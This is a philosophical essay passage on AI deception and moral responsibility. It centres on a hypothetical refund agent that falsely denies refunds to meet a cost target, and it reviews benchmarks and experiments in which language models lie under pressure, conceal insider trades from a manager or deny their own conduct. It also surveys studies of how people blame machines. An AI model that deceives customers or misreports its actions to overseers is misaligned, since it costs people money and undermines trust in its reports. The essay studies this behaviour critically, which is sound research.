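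Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice. But a neuron-by-neuron description of a clerk's brain wouldn't mention commitments either, so their absence from a description of the mechanism proves little. His account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn to predict text written by people, and says that training involves no sampling. In reinforcement learning, however, a model samples its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A developer could have used this method to make the refund agent favour short conversations. A tendency that exists because it was rewarded is a better candidate for a functional aim than anything in a thermometer. But Menace has such tendencies too, and few people would say that it wants to win.

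Other work leaves the matter open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, accepts that a system could in principle monitor its own thinking, or model other minds, without being conscious. This supports Semler's general approach but does not show that any model has moral understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that current models lack moral competence in the strong sense, which includes motivation and concern for others, and describes recent work on measuring whatever moral competence they do have.

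### What the refund agent would need

Semler's four capacities translate into fairly specific requirements for the refund agent:

| Capacity | What the refund agent would need |
|---|---|
| Action | A belief that the customer is entitled, an aim such as saving money, and a false message that results from both |
| Moral concepts | A grasp that misleading customers is wrong even if the retailer's manual allows it, whereas using the wrong greeting is not |
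| Responsiveness to moral reasons | The ability to tell customers the truth because they are entitled to it |
| Moral understanding | The ability to explain why the false message is wrong, and to apply the explanation to a new kind of case |

The belief matters because, without it, the false message is closer to a mistake than a lie. The aim is easier to investigate than the belief. The model rejected large claims far more often than small ones, which suggests that it was trying to save money. But perhaps the larger claims were mostly about older purchases, and the model had learned to associate old purchases with expired rights. A researcher could submit pairs of claims that differ only in the amount, then repeat the test without the cost target in the model's instructions. If the model sent the false message more often for the larger claims in the first test, and stopped sending it in the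 second, the case for an aim would be much stronger. Finding out what the model believed depends on the kinds of tests that researchers use in cases of deception.

Even good test results might not settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about what the tests are testing for. For Dennett, the model wants to save money if we can reliably predict its behavior by supposing that it does. List treats successful prediction only as evidence that the model has the right internal states, so he could accept the same results and still doubt that it wants to save money.

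The moral capacities are also hard to establish. If asked, the refund agent can probably explain well why it's wrong to mislead customers, but it might then mislead the next one. It may understand morality and act badly, as Semler thinks some psychopaths may, or its explanation may have no connection to how it handles claims. To find out which, a researcher would have to test whether moral reasons ever change what it tells customers. For example, the researcher could point out to the agent that a customer is entitled to the truth, then check whether a made-up excuse of the same length works equally well.

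If the refund agent has beliefs and aims but no moral concepts, it acted on purpose but did no wrong, like a toddler who hides a broken cup. If it has all four capacities, it did wrong, and on Semler's view it may also be to blame.

Under mind-less morality, people can reach a verdict much sooner than under a functional account, because they don't have to settle what a belief is before comparing the refund agent's record with a tolerance. A verdict under a functional account might take years of research, and philosophers could still dispute it.

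In return, functional accounts explain wrongdoing much better. A clerk who misreads the policy and a clerk who lies might send the same hundred messages, and a threshold function that counts false messages can't distinguish them. A functional account can, because only the clerk who misread the policy believes the messages. It also explains how a duty could apply to a machine, since a machine that understands the duty can take it as a reason to act. Floridi can call a program a source of evil, but he has no comparable explanation of why it ought to have acted differently.

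Functional accounts have the odd consequence that an unfeeling moral agent could wrong people, but perhaps nobody could wrong it, which is the reverse of a newborn baby's position. List thinks that having rights, unlike being responsible, requires consciousness or at least the potential for it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that such differences are grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions, even if machines could meet every standard condition for moral agency.

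### Acting before the evidence is in

Behdadi and Munthe would ask, without waiting for the research, which practices should include machines, and the answer can differ between practices. The retailer can repay its customers without knowing anything about the model's beliefs, but to rely on the model's explanations of its decisions, it needs to know whether those explanations reflect how the model actually decided.

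Behdadi and Munthe suggest that when we are unsure whether something is a moral agent, we should treat it as one, because they think it is worse to exclude a real moral agent than to include something that isn't one. That seems doubtful for the refund agent. If people wrongly treat it as a moral agent, the retailer has something else to blame, and customers may find it harder to get their money back. It isn't obvious that anyone loses much if people wrongly treat it as a mere tool, at least if the model feels nothing.

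Behdadi and Munthe also raise what they call the demarcation problem. Any test that keeps machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening the test to include all those people may let in machines that don't belong. If the retailer accepts an apology only from somebody who feels remorse, a clerk who is a psychopath could never apologise for lying to a customer. But if it's enough to admit the lie, explain why it was wrong and promise not to repeat it, the refund agent could probably write an acceptable apology today, even though it would have no memory of it when the next customer wrote in.

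## Deception without an intention to deceive

Calling the refund agent's messages deceptive seems to attribute an intention to the agent, because the usual definition of deception requires one. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, take that definition from the philosopher James Mahon, who holds that to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one does not believe to be true.

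Lying, unlike deception, doesn't have to succeed. A liar says something she believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it, but she has still lied if the listener doesn't. Deception can also happen without a false statement, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the examples of a feint in sport and leaving something out of a conversation. It also lists ways of saying false things without lying, such as jokes, fiction and mistakes.

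Under the usual definition, the refund agent deceived the customers who believed it only if it intended them to believe that their right to a refund had expired and did not believe this itself. Evidence that it had misread the policy would refute the charge, and so would evidence that it wasn't trying to make them believe anything. But someone who thinks that no program has beliefs or intentions can dismiss the charge without looking at any evidence. This is a good reason to look for a definition that depends less on mental states.

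### Fireflies and false alarms

Female Photuris fireflies imitate the flashes of Photinus, another kind of firefly, and eat the males that come looking for a mate. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, think such cases create a dilemma. If deception requires an intention, fireflies don't deceive, although biologists and most other people think they do. If it only requires causing a false belief, every honest mistake that misleads someone is a deception.

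Most biologists avoid both results by replacing the intention with a benefit. The philosopher Brian Skyrms put this view in mathematical form. A signal *m* carries information about a state of the world *q* if it changes the probability of *q*, and the amount in bits is

*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [*P*(*q* | *m*) / *P*(*q*)]

Suppose there is a 1 in 8 chance that a Photinus female is in a particular bush, and the chance rises to 1 in 2 when a male sees the right flash there. The flash then carries log₂(0.5/0.125) = 2 bits in favour of a mate. If a Photuris sent it, those 2 bits are misinformation, which Skyrms defines as making something false more probable or something true less probable. The signal is also deceptive if signals of its type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver, compared with what would happen if the receiver responded in the best way to the true state. The flash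 meets this condition because the Photuris gets a meal and the male dies.

One can refute a charge of deception on this account by showing that the signal doesn't misinform or that it doesn't benefit the sender. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives an example of false reports that need not mislead anyone. Eight language models reported a number to a receiver whose interests differed from theirs by a fixed amount. By default, the models added that amount to the true number. If the true number was 40 and the difference was 5, they would report 45, and a receiver who knew this pattern could subtract 5 to recover the true number.

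Artiga and Paternotte think that deception typically involves benefit and harm but doesn't require them. People tell white lies for the listener's good, and some will even tell a lie that leaves them slightly worse off and helps somebody else a lot. Deception doesn't always involve a signal either. For example, a cichlid in Lake Malawi plays dead and attacks the small scavengers that come to feed on it.

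Something is deceptive, on their own definition, if it has the function of misinforming somebody (or of keeping information from them) and does misinform them. A thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals have hearts. In nature such explanations come from natural selection, while in human affairs they can come from somebody's intention.

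This theory separates deception from error without reference to benefits. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a branch for a snake and gives an alarm call misleads the others, but the call is an error, since capuchins have alarm calls because they usually warn of real predators. Low-ranking capuchins also call when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant animals from the food. If they do this because it has worked, the false alarm is deceptive. Refuting the charge would require showing that the behaviour arose for some other reason, so the relevant evidence is the behaviour's history. Later work on *deception as mimicry* defends a refined version of this theory and argues that game theorists have put too much emphasis on signals.

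### False beliefs as a means to something else

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), whose main interest in *AI Deception* is risk, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The system must regularly produce false beliefs in a way that promotes some outcome connected with how people trained or use it, but it doesn't need literal beliefs or goals of its own.

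Park and colleagues give the example of CICERO, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta had trained it to be largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there. In another game, it went offline for ten minutes, and when a human player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That reply alone would not prove much, but Park and colleagues found many cases of deception in the transcripts, and these tended to help CICERO win.

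A critic could refute this kind of charge by showing that the false beliefs were a coincidence. If CICERO had made false promises just as often when they hurt its position, there would be no reason to connect them with winning.

But the definition is very broad. Park and colleagues also apply it to language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because a model that imitates human text is pursuing something other than truth. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that such a model repeats the misconception because it is common in the training text, and would do so whether or not anybody believed it. The model does not favour the statement because it will mislead. Shkolnikov accepts the definition for sorting risks but thinks it is too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood, and this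 seems right.

### Reading intentions off behaviour

In 2023, Ward and others proposed a more demanding definition, which Sahbane and colleagues restate. It keeps belief and intention but defines both by what an agent does and would do in other circumstances. They explain it with a small war game.

A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. An opponent sees what it does and decides whether to attack, but benefits from attacking only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

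The opponent does best by attacking only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 point if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so it defends, and the opponent leaves it alone.

Three definitions apply to this game:

- Belief: an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. The opponent believes that the signaller is strong, because it holds back and would have attacked if it had seen the weakness.
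- Intention: an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would accept the other policy if the outcome were certain anyway. If the opponent were never going to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.
- Deception: an agent deceives another about something if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the matter, and the deceiver doesn't share that belief.

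Under this definition, a deceiver only has to lack the false belief and intend the opponent's decision, whereas the usual definition requires it to intend the false belief itself. The signaller can therefore deceive even though it has no belief about its own strength by the behavioural test, since it always defends and nothing it does depends on whether it is weak.

An agent accused of deception has two possible defences. The first is that it acted throughout as though the falsehood were true. The second is that it would have done the same thing even if the other party's decision had been certain from the start.

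### With and without the cost target

The refund agent falsely denied 9 percent of the $100 claims and 1 percent of the $20 claims. Suppose the retailer deletes the cost target from the agent's instructions and reruns the same 2,000 claims, and both rates are now 1 percent. False denials fall from 90 to 10 in the $100 group and stay at 10 in the $20 group.

*JANUS* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison, keeping the evidence fixed and examining how a model communicates it with and without an institution's goal. This can also reveal slanted messages in which every statement is true.

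Chance can't plausibly explain the drop from 90 to 10, which is more than eight times its standard error if the claims are independent. The difficulty of judging large claims can't explain it either, since they would be just as hard to judge without the target. So about 80 of the false denials depended on the target, all of them for large claims, where a denial saved the most money. The other 20 look like ordinary error, because they are spread evenly over large and small claims and don't depend on whether anyone wants to save money.

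The counts don't show which 80 messages these were. If the target only ever adds denials, the chance that it caused a particular false message is about 8 in 9 in the $100 group and close to zero in the $20 group.

What would refute the charge of deception still depends on the account:

| Account | What would refute the charge against the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The usual definition | It took the right to have expired, or was not trying to make customers believe so |
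| Skyrms's signalling account | Customers discount the message, or the sender gains nothing from it |
| Artiga and Paternotte | The tendency to send the message arose for some reason other than its misleading effect |
| Park and colleagues | False denials are as common when they save nothing as when they save money |
| The causal-game definition in Sahbane and colleagues | It would send the same message even if the claim were certain to fail anyway |

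The pattern strongly supports the charge as Park and colleagues understand it. The false beliefs are systematic, and they promote low costs.

Skyrms's account raises the question of who the sender is. The target led to false denials of a further $8,000 in claims, but any saving went to the retailer, not the model. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) deals with this by counting whatever helps a model carry out its instructions as a benefit. It defines a message as deceptive if the message communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, and a trusting recipient who acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions. This fits the 80 messages well, but it also fits the ten in the same group that the agent would have sent anyway, since those save the retailer money too. It is hard to distinguish a useful mistake from a deception using a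 definition that applies to one message at a time.

On Artiga and Paternotte's account, the same pattern is surprisingly weak evidence of deception. The developer rewarded short conversations in training. If false denials ended conversations because customers believed them, and the reward made such denials more common, then misleading people is part of why the tendency exists. But a tendency with that history should appear in small claims as well as large ones, and should persist when a cost target added later is removed, and this one does neither. Perhaps training rewarded something more general, such as saying whatever gets the result that the instructions favour, but only the training records could show this.

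The causal-game definition requires another test. The retailer could leave the target in place but tell the agent that another department will reject a particular claim whatever the agent writes. If the agent then tells the customer the truth, it had been sending the false message in order to stop the claim. Deleting the target is a different test because it removes the aim instead of guaranteeing the result.

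Neither test shows what the agent knew. A clerk under pressure to cut costs may talk herself into a strict reading of the refund policy and honestly believe the customer is too late. The cost target might likewise change how the agent reads the policy. In that case the target would still cause the false denials, but they would be biased errors rather than lies.

### Checking what the model knows

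To tell a lie from a mistake, researchers need to find out separately what a model takes to be true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this with 1,500 tests, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also give the model a prompt in which honesty conflicts with another objective. The model lies if its statement under this pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. The poverty rate was 11.4 percent, so a model that takes it to be 4 percent, and still says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

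Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent of the tests, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). On the same benchmark, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3 percent, while Meta's Code World Model scored around 45 percent.

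Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement, but they build that intention into the scenarios and don't test for it. As a check, they took GPT-4o out of its role afterwards and asked whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6 percent of the clear cases. This supports the labels but is weak evidence about intentions, because a model can compare its earlier answer with the facts and call it a lie without having intended anything when it gave the answer.

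Shkolnikov shows how asking a model about a secret choice can mislead. Two models were told to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Each model's runs then all had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own choice. When Shkolnikov later asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the instructions supplied a secret choice beforehand, the models put about 99.9 percent of the probability on it. The models could therefore retain a secret choice they had been given, but they also reported choices they had never made.

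*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closest to the refund agent. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 customer-service cases in eight areas, including retail refunds. In 64 of them, the company owes the customer what they ask for. Before each conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled. Only cases where it answers correctly count towards its score. The model then talks to a simulated customer, with a private business objective that never mentions lying. In one case, the agent refuses to refund a customer's card, citing a rule about opened packages that it made up.

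Under the business objective, the 18 models made false claims in about 24 to 25 percent of cases on average. With customers who began with little trust in the agent, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made no false claims, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in 53 percent of cases. When the agent was instructed to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate with the low-trust customers rose from 9 to 88 percent. Testing whether a model lies when ordered to therefore reveals very little about what it will do with an ordinary cost target.

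The neutral question excludes simple ignorance, which makes it a better test than counting denials. It doesn't exclude the strict clerk's kind of error, because a model could read the policy correctly when nothing depends on it and misread it when it has a target to meet. The benchmark also includes conversations without the conflicting objective, to measure how often a model makes false claims anyway. As with the refund agent, the excess over this baseline suggests deception.

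How often an agent deceives depends on how obvious the temptation is. *DecepEval* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive to deceive in tasks that involved using software tools, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. Deception fell from 58.7 to 19.3 percent, and outright refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. These results come from one model, and the conditions always came in the same order. But a retailer that tested its agent only with obvious temptations could easily conclude, wrongly, that a modest cost target was safe.

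### What the listener already knows

Knowing the truth and saying something else is still not quite deception. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it makes the trade and denies it. Although the denial looks like a cover-up, the second toss does not depend on the first, and nothing in the machine selects the denial because of its effect on anyone.

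A better test is to change what the listener knows. Shkolnikov put two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in the role of a trading system that has acted on a secret tip about a merger. A manager, Amy, asks whether it had received non-public information. In one version of the instructions, Amy doesn't know where the idea for the trade came from. In the other, she already knows about the tip. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before random sampling selected an answer.

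When no money was at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, if Amy was uninformed. An ordinary mistake about the tip would not depend on what Amy knew. However, the effect varied greatly with wording, from 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions to 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

One could do the same with the refund agent by adding to its instructions that the customer has just read the refund policy and understands it. If the false denials become much rarer, the agent was sending them partly because they would mislead.

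This is better evidence than a lopsided error rate alone. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tests for deception that the prompt doesn't invite, using puzzles about whether one person can contact another through a chain of links. Shkolnikov objects that models may err more in one direction because one kind of puzzle is harder, and that they gain no evident advantage from misleading the user.

Shkolnikov also doubts that any experiment so far shows a deceptive aim belonging to the model itself, since in each case the aim might come from the prompt or the training data. In the trading scenario, spelling out a misleading tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with supplying only an objective and a motive for concealment. So the models were far from inventing the whole strategy themselves. But the origin of an aim doesn't determine whether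 there was deception, and under Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit, the objective can come from outside the model.

### The chimpanzee and the swan

In the late 1960s and 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Many researchers thought apes were learning to talk. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

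In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers who study deception and similar behaviour in AI are repeating these mistakes. They think the field relies too much on striking anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, and describes models as wanting and intending things when the results don't justify it. In a famous story, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a visual puzzle for it. Park and colleagues present this as strategic deception, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, and that the prompts aren't public.

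They recommend caution about the word "deception" unless an experiment shows that the system had an accurate representation of the facts while giving out false information. Fireflies would probably fail this test. In October 2026, for example, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of an agent that had falsely denied its own conduct. Such a denial could be a lie or a mistake.

One reply is that researchers can often read the intention in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Summerfield and colleagues agree that this is suggestive, but they answer, convincingly, that the written reasoning may only partly reflect how the model reached its answer. Another reply is that weak evidence should be enough when the stakes are high. Their answer, also convincing, is that the stakes can affect what people do about a risk but shouldn't affect how they assess the evidence.

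Their argument is weaker when they compare a model to an actor, who can play a swindler without being one. Park and colleagues had already responded to the idea that language models only play roles, arguing that a system can unexpectedly take on a deceptive role and do harm in it. Unlike a theatre audience, the refund agent's customers don't know they are watching a performance, and they lose money.

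The warning applies most strongly to claims about intention. It applies much less to the functional accounts, which never relied on inferring mental states from transcripts, and newer experiments include many of the controls it calls for. KnownLieBench checks knowledge first, and Shkolnikov varies what the listener knows. In early work on accurate representations, a pilot study that accompanied KnownLieBench looked inside two models for a signal that a customer was entitled. At the customer's question, the signal was about the same under honest and deceptive instructions, but when the model began its answer, the signal was weaker under deceptive instructions. The study doesn't treat this signal as a belief.

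### Damage or untruthfulness

Suppose the refund agent fails all of these tests. If it doesn't intend to deceive, it still isn't obvious what would be wrong with its deception.

One view is that deception without an intention to deceive is wrong because of the damage it does to the people deceived. A customer who is misled by the agent's message gives up a claim that she would otherwise have pursued. She loses $100 and the chance to make an informed decision. This damage doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, but it does depend on how trusting the customer is. Among the 11 models that lied most in KnownLieBench, about 18 percent of lies under the business objective succeeded with customers who began with little trust, and 58 percent with those who began with a lot. The models lied about equally often to both groups, so on this view the same conduct was about three times as bad towards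 the trusting customers.

This leaves out the customer who saw through the message. She believed nothing false and got her refund, but most people would think she had a complaint too. If the wrong is breaking a norm of truthfulness, it makes no difference whether she believed the message.

The difficulty is to say which norm. Only something with beliefs can break a norm against saying what one believes to be false. All 100 messages broke the norm against saying what is false, so that norm does not distinguish the 20 that look like errors from the other 80. A norm that fits functional deception better is that what you tell people should not depend on what it would be useful for them to believe. The 80 messages broke this norm because the agent would not have sent them without the cost target, and one can establish that without deciding whether the agent has beliefs.

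According to the argument from duty, though, a norm binds only those it can guide. If it can't guide the refund agent, it has to apply to the people who wrote the agent's instructions. They can easily follow it by removing the cost target before any customer believes a false message.

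## How people judge wrongness and blame in machines

A customer who finds out that the refund agent misled her may say that the chatbot lied, or that it knew she was owed the money. She probably won't ask which norm it broke. Psychologists and philosophers have studied when people say such things, mostly by asking them to read vignettes (short invented stories) and rate the characters.

These experiments can show whether ordinary people already separate evil from blame, as Floridi does, or would have to learn a new way of talking. They can also show whether condemning a machine has side effects, such as people judging its owner more leniently. They can't show that the judgements are correct. If most people said that a thermostat knew the room was cold, we would learn how they use the word "knew", but not whether the thermostat knew anything.

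### Jarvis and the fertilizer

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 people in the United States one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions a dry season followed and many people fell seriously ill, while in others rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody was hurt. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

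The table gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| | Who Jarvis was | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongness** | 0.001 | 0.189 | 0.018 |
| **Blame** | 0.038 | 0.219 | 0.002 |

In a preprint of *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer predicted that participants would blame the human most, the company less and the robot least, but participants blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less, mainly when people fell ill, and they blamed it less in those cases than when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are real victims, people play down the robot's part because they want to find a human who can answer for the harm.

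The knowledge column is the important one for mind-less morality. If the ordinary concept of wrongness ignored the agent's mind, Jarvis's knowledge should have affected blame a lot and wrongness very little. It affected both about equally, for the robot as much as for the human. So these participants did not use "wrong" the way Floridi uses "evil". The result also fits badly with the usual view that the man who took the wrong coat did wrong but has an excuse.

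### A robot with no concept of pollution

A follow-up experiment seems to support Floridi. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a version of the story in which Jarvis was always a robot but its abilities varied. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced one had all these concepts and could form hypotheses about what people think and feel. The most advanced also had something like emotions. For example, it had learned "distress" from running low on battery. All three were aware of a 20 percent chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway.

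The robot's abilities had a large effect on whether people agreed that it knew it was putting health at risk (0.347) and a fairly large effect on blame (0.131). They had almost none on wrongness (0.003). People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, but thought it just as wrong for it to use the fertilizer. (The quasi-emotions made no difference, which is mildly bad news for the view that blame requires feeling, at least as an account of what ordinary people think.)

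Kneer and Stuart point out that this allows for wrong acts for which nobody is to blame. It seems hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where ignorance made the act seem much less wrong. Perhaps the simplest robot had just enough of a mind for people to judge its act wrong. It was at least "aware" of the risk of pollution, although it's hard to see how it could be without the concept. The ignorant Jarvis in the first experiment knew nothing about the risk.

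The wording may also matter. Participants in the follow-up rated the statement "It was wrong for Jarvis to use the new fertilizer". Somebody might agree and mean only that it shouldn't have happened, like the manager who reads the refund agent's logs, and not that Jarvis itself acted wrongly. Participants did think it more wrong of the company to put the simplest robot in charge of the fields than either of the others. Neither experiment asked who ought to have acted differently, which could separate the two readings.

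Other studies suggest that people partly separate judgements of wrongness from judgements of blame. Stuart and Kneer describe earlier work by Voiklis and others in which people justified calling an act wrong by citing its consequences and rules against it, but justified blame by citing the agent's thoughts, intentions and ability to choose. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* often called an AI system's conduct bad but faulted a human, either the user who had kept arguing with it or whoever built it. One participant said "it's a problem with the programmer".

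### Whether people mean it when they say a robot knew

People who say that a robot "knew" something may be speaking loosely, as we might say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes when its indicator comes on. Stuart and Kneer tested this by showing participants the story again and asking them to rate four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. If people had been speaking loosely about the robot, they would have preferred the more cautious statements for the robot but not for the human. They did not (the effect was 0.004 and not statistically significant), and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute real knowledge to robots.

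That conclusion seems too strong. In the versions where Jarvis knew, participants had read that "Jarvis knows this", so those who agreed may only have been repeating the story. The story didn't mention whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, and average ratings for wanting to were below the midpoint for all three agents. The four statements also got similar ratings when Jarvis was human. A human employee literally knows things, so participants who understood the quotation marks around "knows" as intended should have rejected that statement for him. Many probably ignored the marks. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so a participant could agree with all four statements without contradiction.

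When researchers ask more directly about machines' minds, people are more reserved. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people rated AI systems in stories based on real incidents. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 2.5 for awareness, planning and intentional decisions, and 1.6 for emotions and personality. PsyPost (2023) reports an experiment by Longin and others in which people held an AI driving assistant partly responsible for what happened on the road, yet consistently described it as a tool. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants explained how much responsibility they thought chatbots have for their own actions. About 31 percent pointed to the humans behind the chatbot, and about 30 percent called chatbots machines without consciousness.

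This also doesn't prove that people are speaking loosely when they say a chatbot knows things. Someone can deny that a chatbot is conscious and still think it literally knows things, as Semler does about her imaginary robot.

The link between seeing a mind in a system and blaming it is clearer, though its strength depends on what participants are asked. Among Joo's participants, those who saw more of a mind in the AI also held it more responsible, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.39 for the two kinds of mental capacity. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. Joo's study is the better test because it asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants use in daily life.

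### Choosing the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts, which is closer to the case of a language model with a cost target than a robot on a farm is. In one version, the user tells the system to do this. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and it decides by itself to hack the accounts. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. About 50 to 80 British and American participants read each version and rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

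| | Told to hack | Told only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| **Human instructs, AI hacks** | human 87, AI 47 | human 50, AI 74 |
| **AI instructs, human hacks** | AI 57, human 87 | AI 26, human 94 |

Participants always blamed the AI system less than a human who had done the same thing, but they blamed it more than its user when it chose the crime itself. In a further version, the AI system also began to seek power and set its own goal, but its blame stayed at about 73. These participants seem to have cared about who chose the means, whatever the philosophical merits of the objection that AI systems are not agents because their goals come from people. The refund agent is most like the system that was told only to make money, because the retailer gave it a target and it found its own way to meet it.

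Not every experiment finds that people judge machines less harshly than humans. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about driving, medicine and the military, and found that breaking a norm raised blame by a similar amount for humans and machines. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about human and AI therapists. Carro and Lagnado report that participants blamed the two similarly.

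Working with an AI system can even increase the responsibility people assign to a human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. They described a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without saying which member was at fault. Participants held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human. The difference was between 7 and 14 points out of 100 (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations), and it appeared even when participants imagined being the human.

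Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy explained the effect and perceived mind did not. They use "autonomy" to mean something like the freedom to choose without outside constraints, which is much closer to Himma's free choice than to Floridi's autonomy. The finding therefore may not support Floridi's test for agency.

### Whether blaming the system lets the company off

If people blame the refund agent, they might blame the retailer less. Whether experiments find this depends a good deal on how they ask.

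Joo's 180 participants had to divide 100 percent of the responsibility for each incident. On average, they gave about 8 percent to the AI, 40 to the programmer, 35 to the company and 17 to the government. Each extra point on the scale for perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 percentage points less for the company.

In a later experiment, 101 people read about an AI system that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Half of them learned that it was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Tony got 10.2 percent of the responsibility, compared with 5.8 percent for the nameless version, and the company's share was 23.2 percent instead of 29.5. (The drop for the company only just reached significance, on a test that looked for a change in one direction.)

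Joo also ran an experiment in which 163 people rated each party's fault separately. Describing the AI as a tall man of thirty with a dog raised its fault rating from 2.4 to 3.0 out of 7. The company's rating was also slightly higher, at 6.0 instead of 5.6, though this could have been chance. So the company received less blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total, where any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's.

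The other evidence that companies benefit is suggestive at best. In a study of an AI home assistant with 430 participants, Mello and colleagues found that people who held the AI more responsible held its maker less responsible (a correlation of −0.68). But prior beliefs could explain this, since people who already think makers must answer for their products would rate the company's responsibility high and the AI's low, however human the assistant seemed. Kneer and Stuart's participants judged the farming company less reckless when it used a more advanced robot. They also blamed the company less, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Both judgments could be sensible, because leaving fertilizer to a robot with no concept of pollution is more careless than leaving it to one that has the concept.

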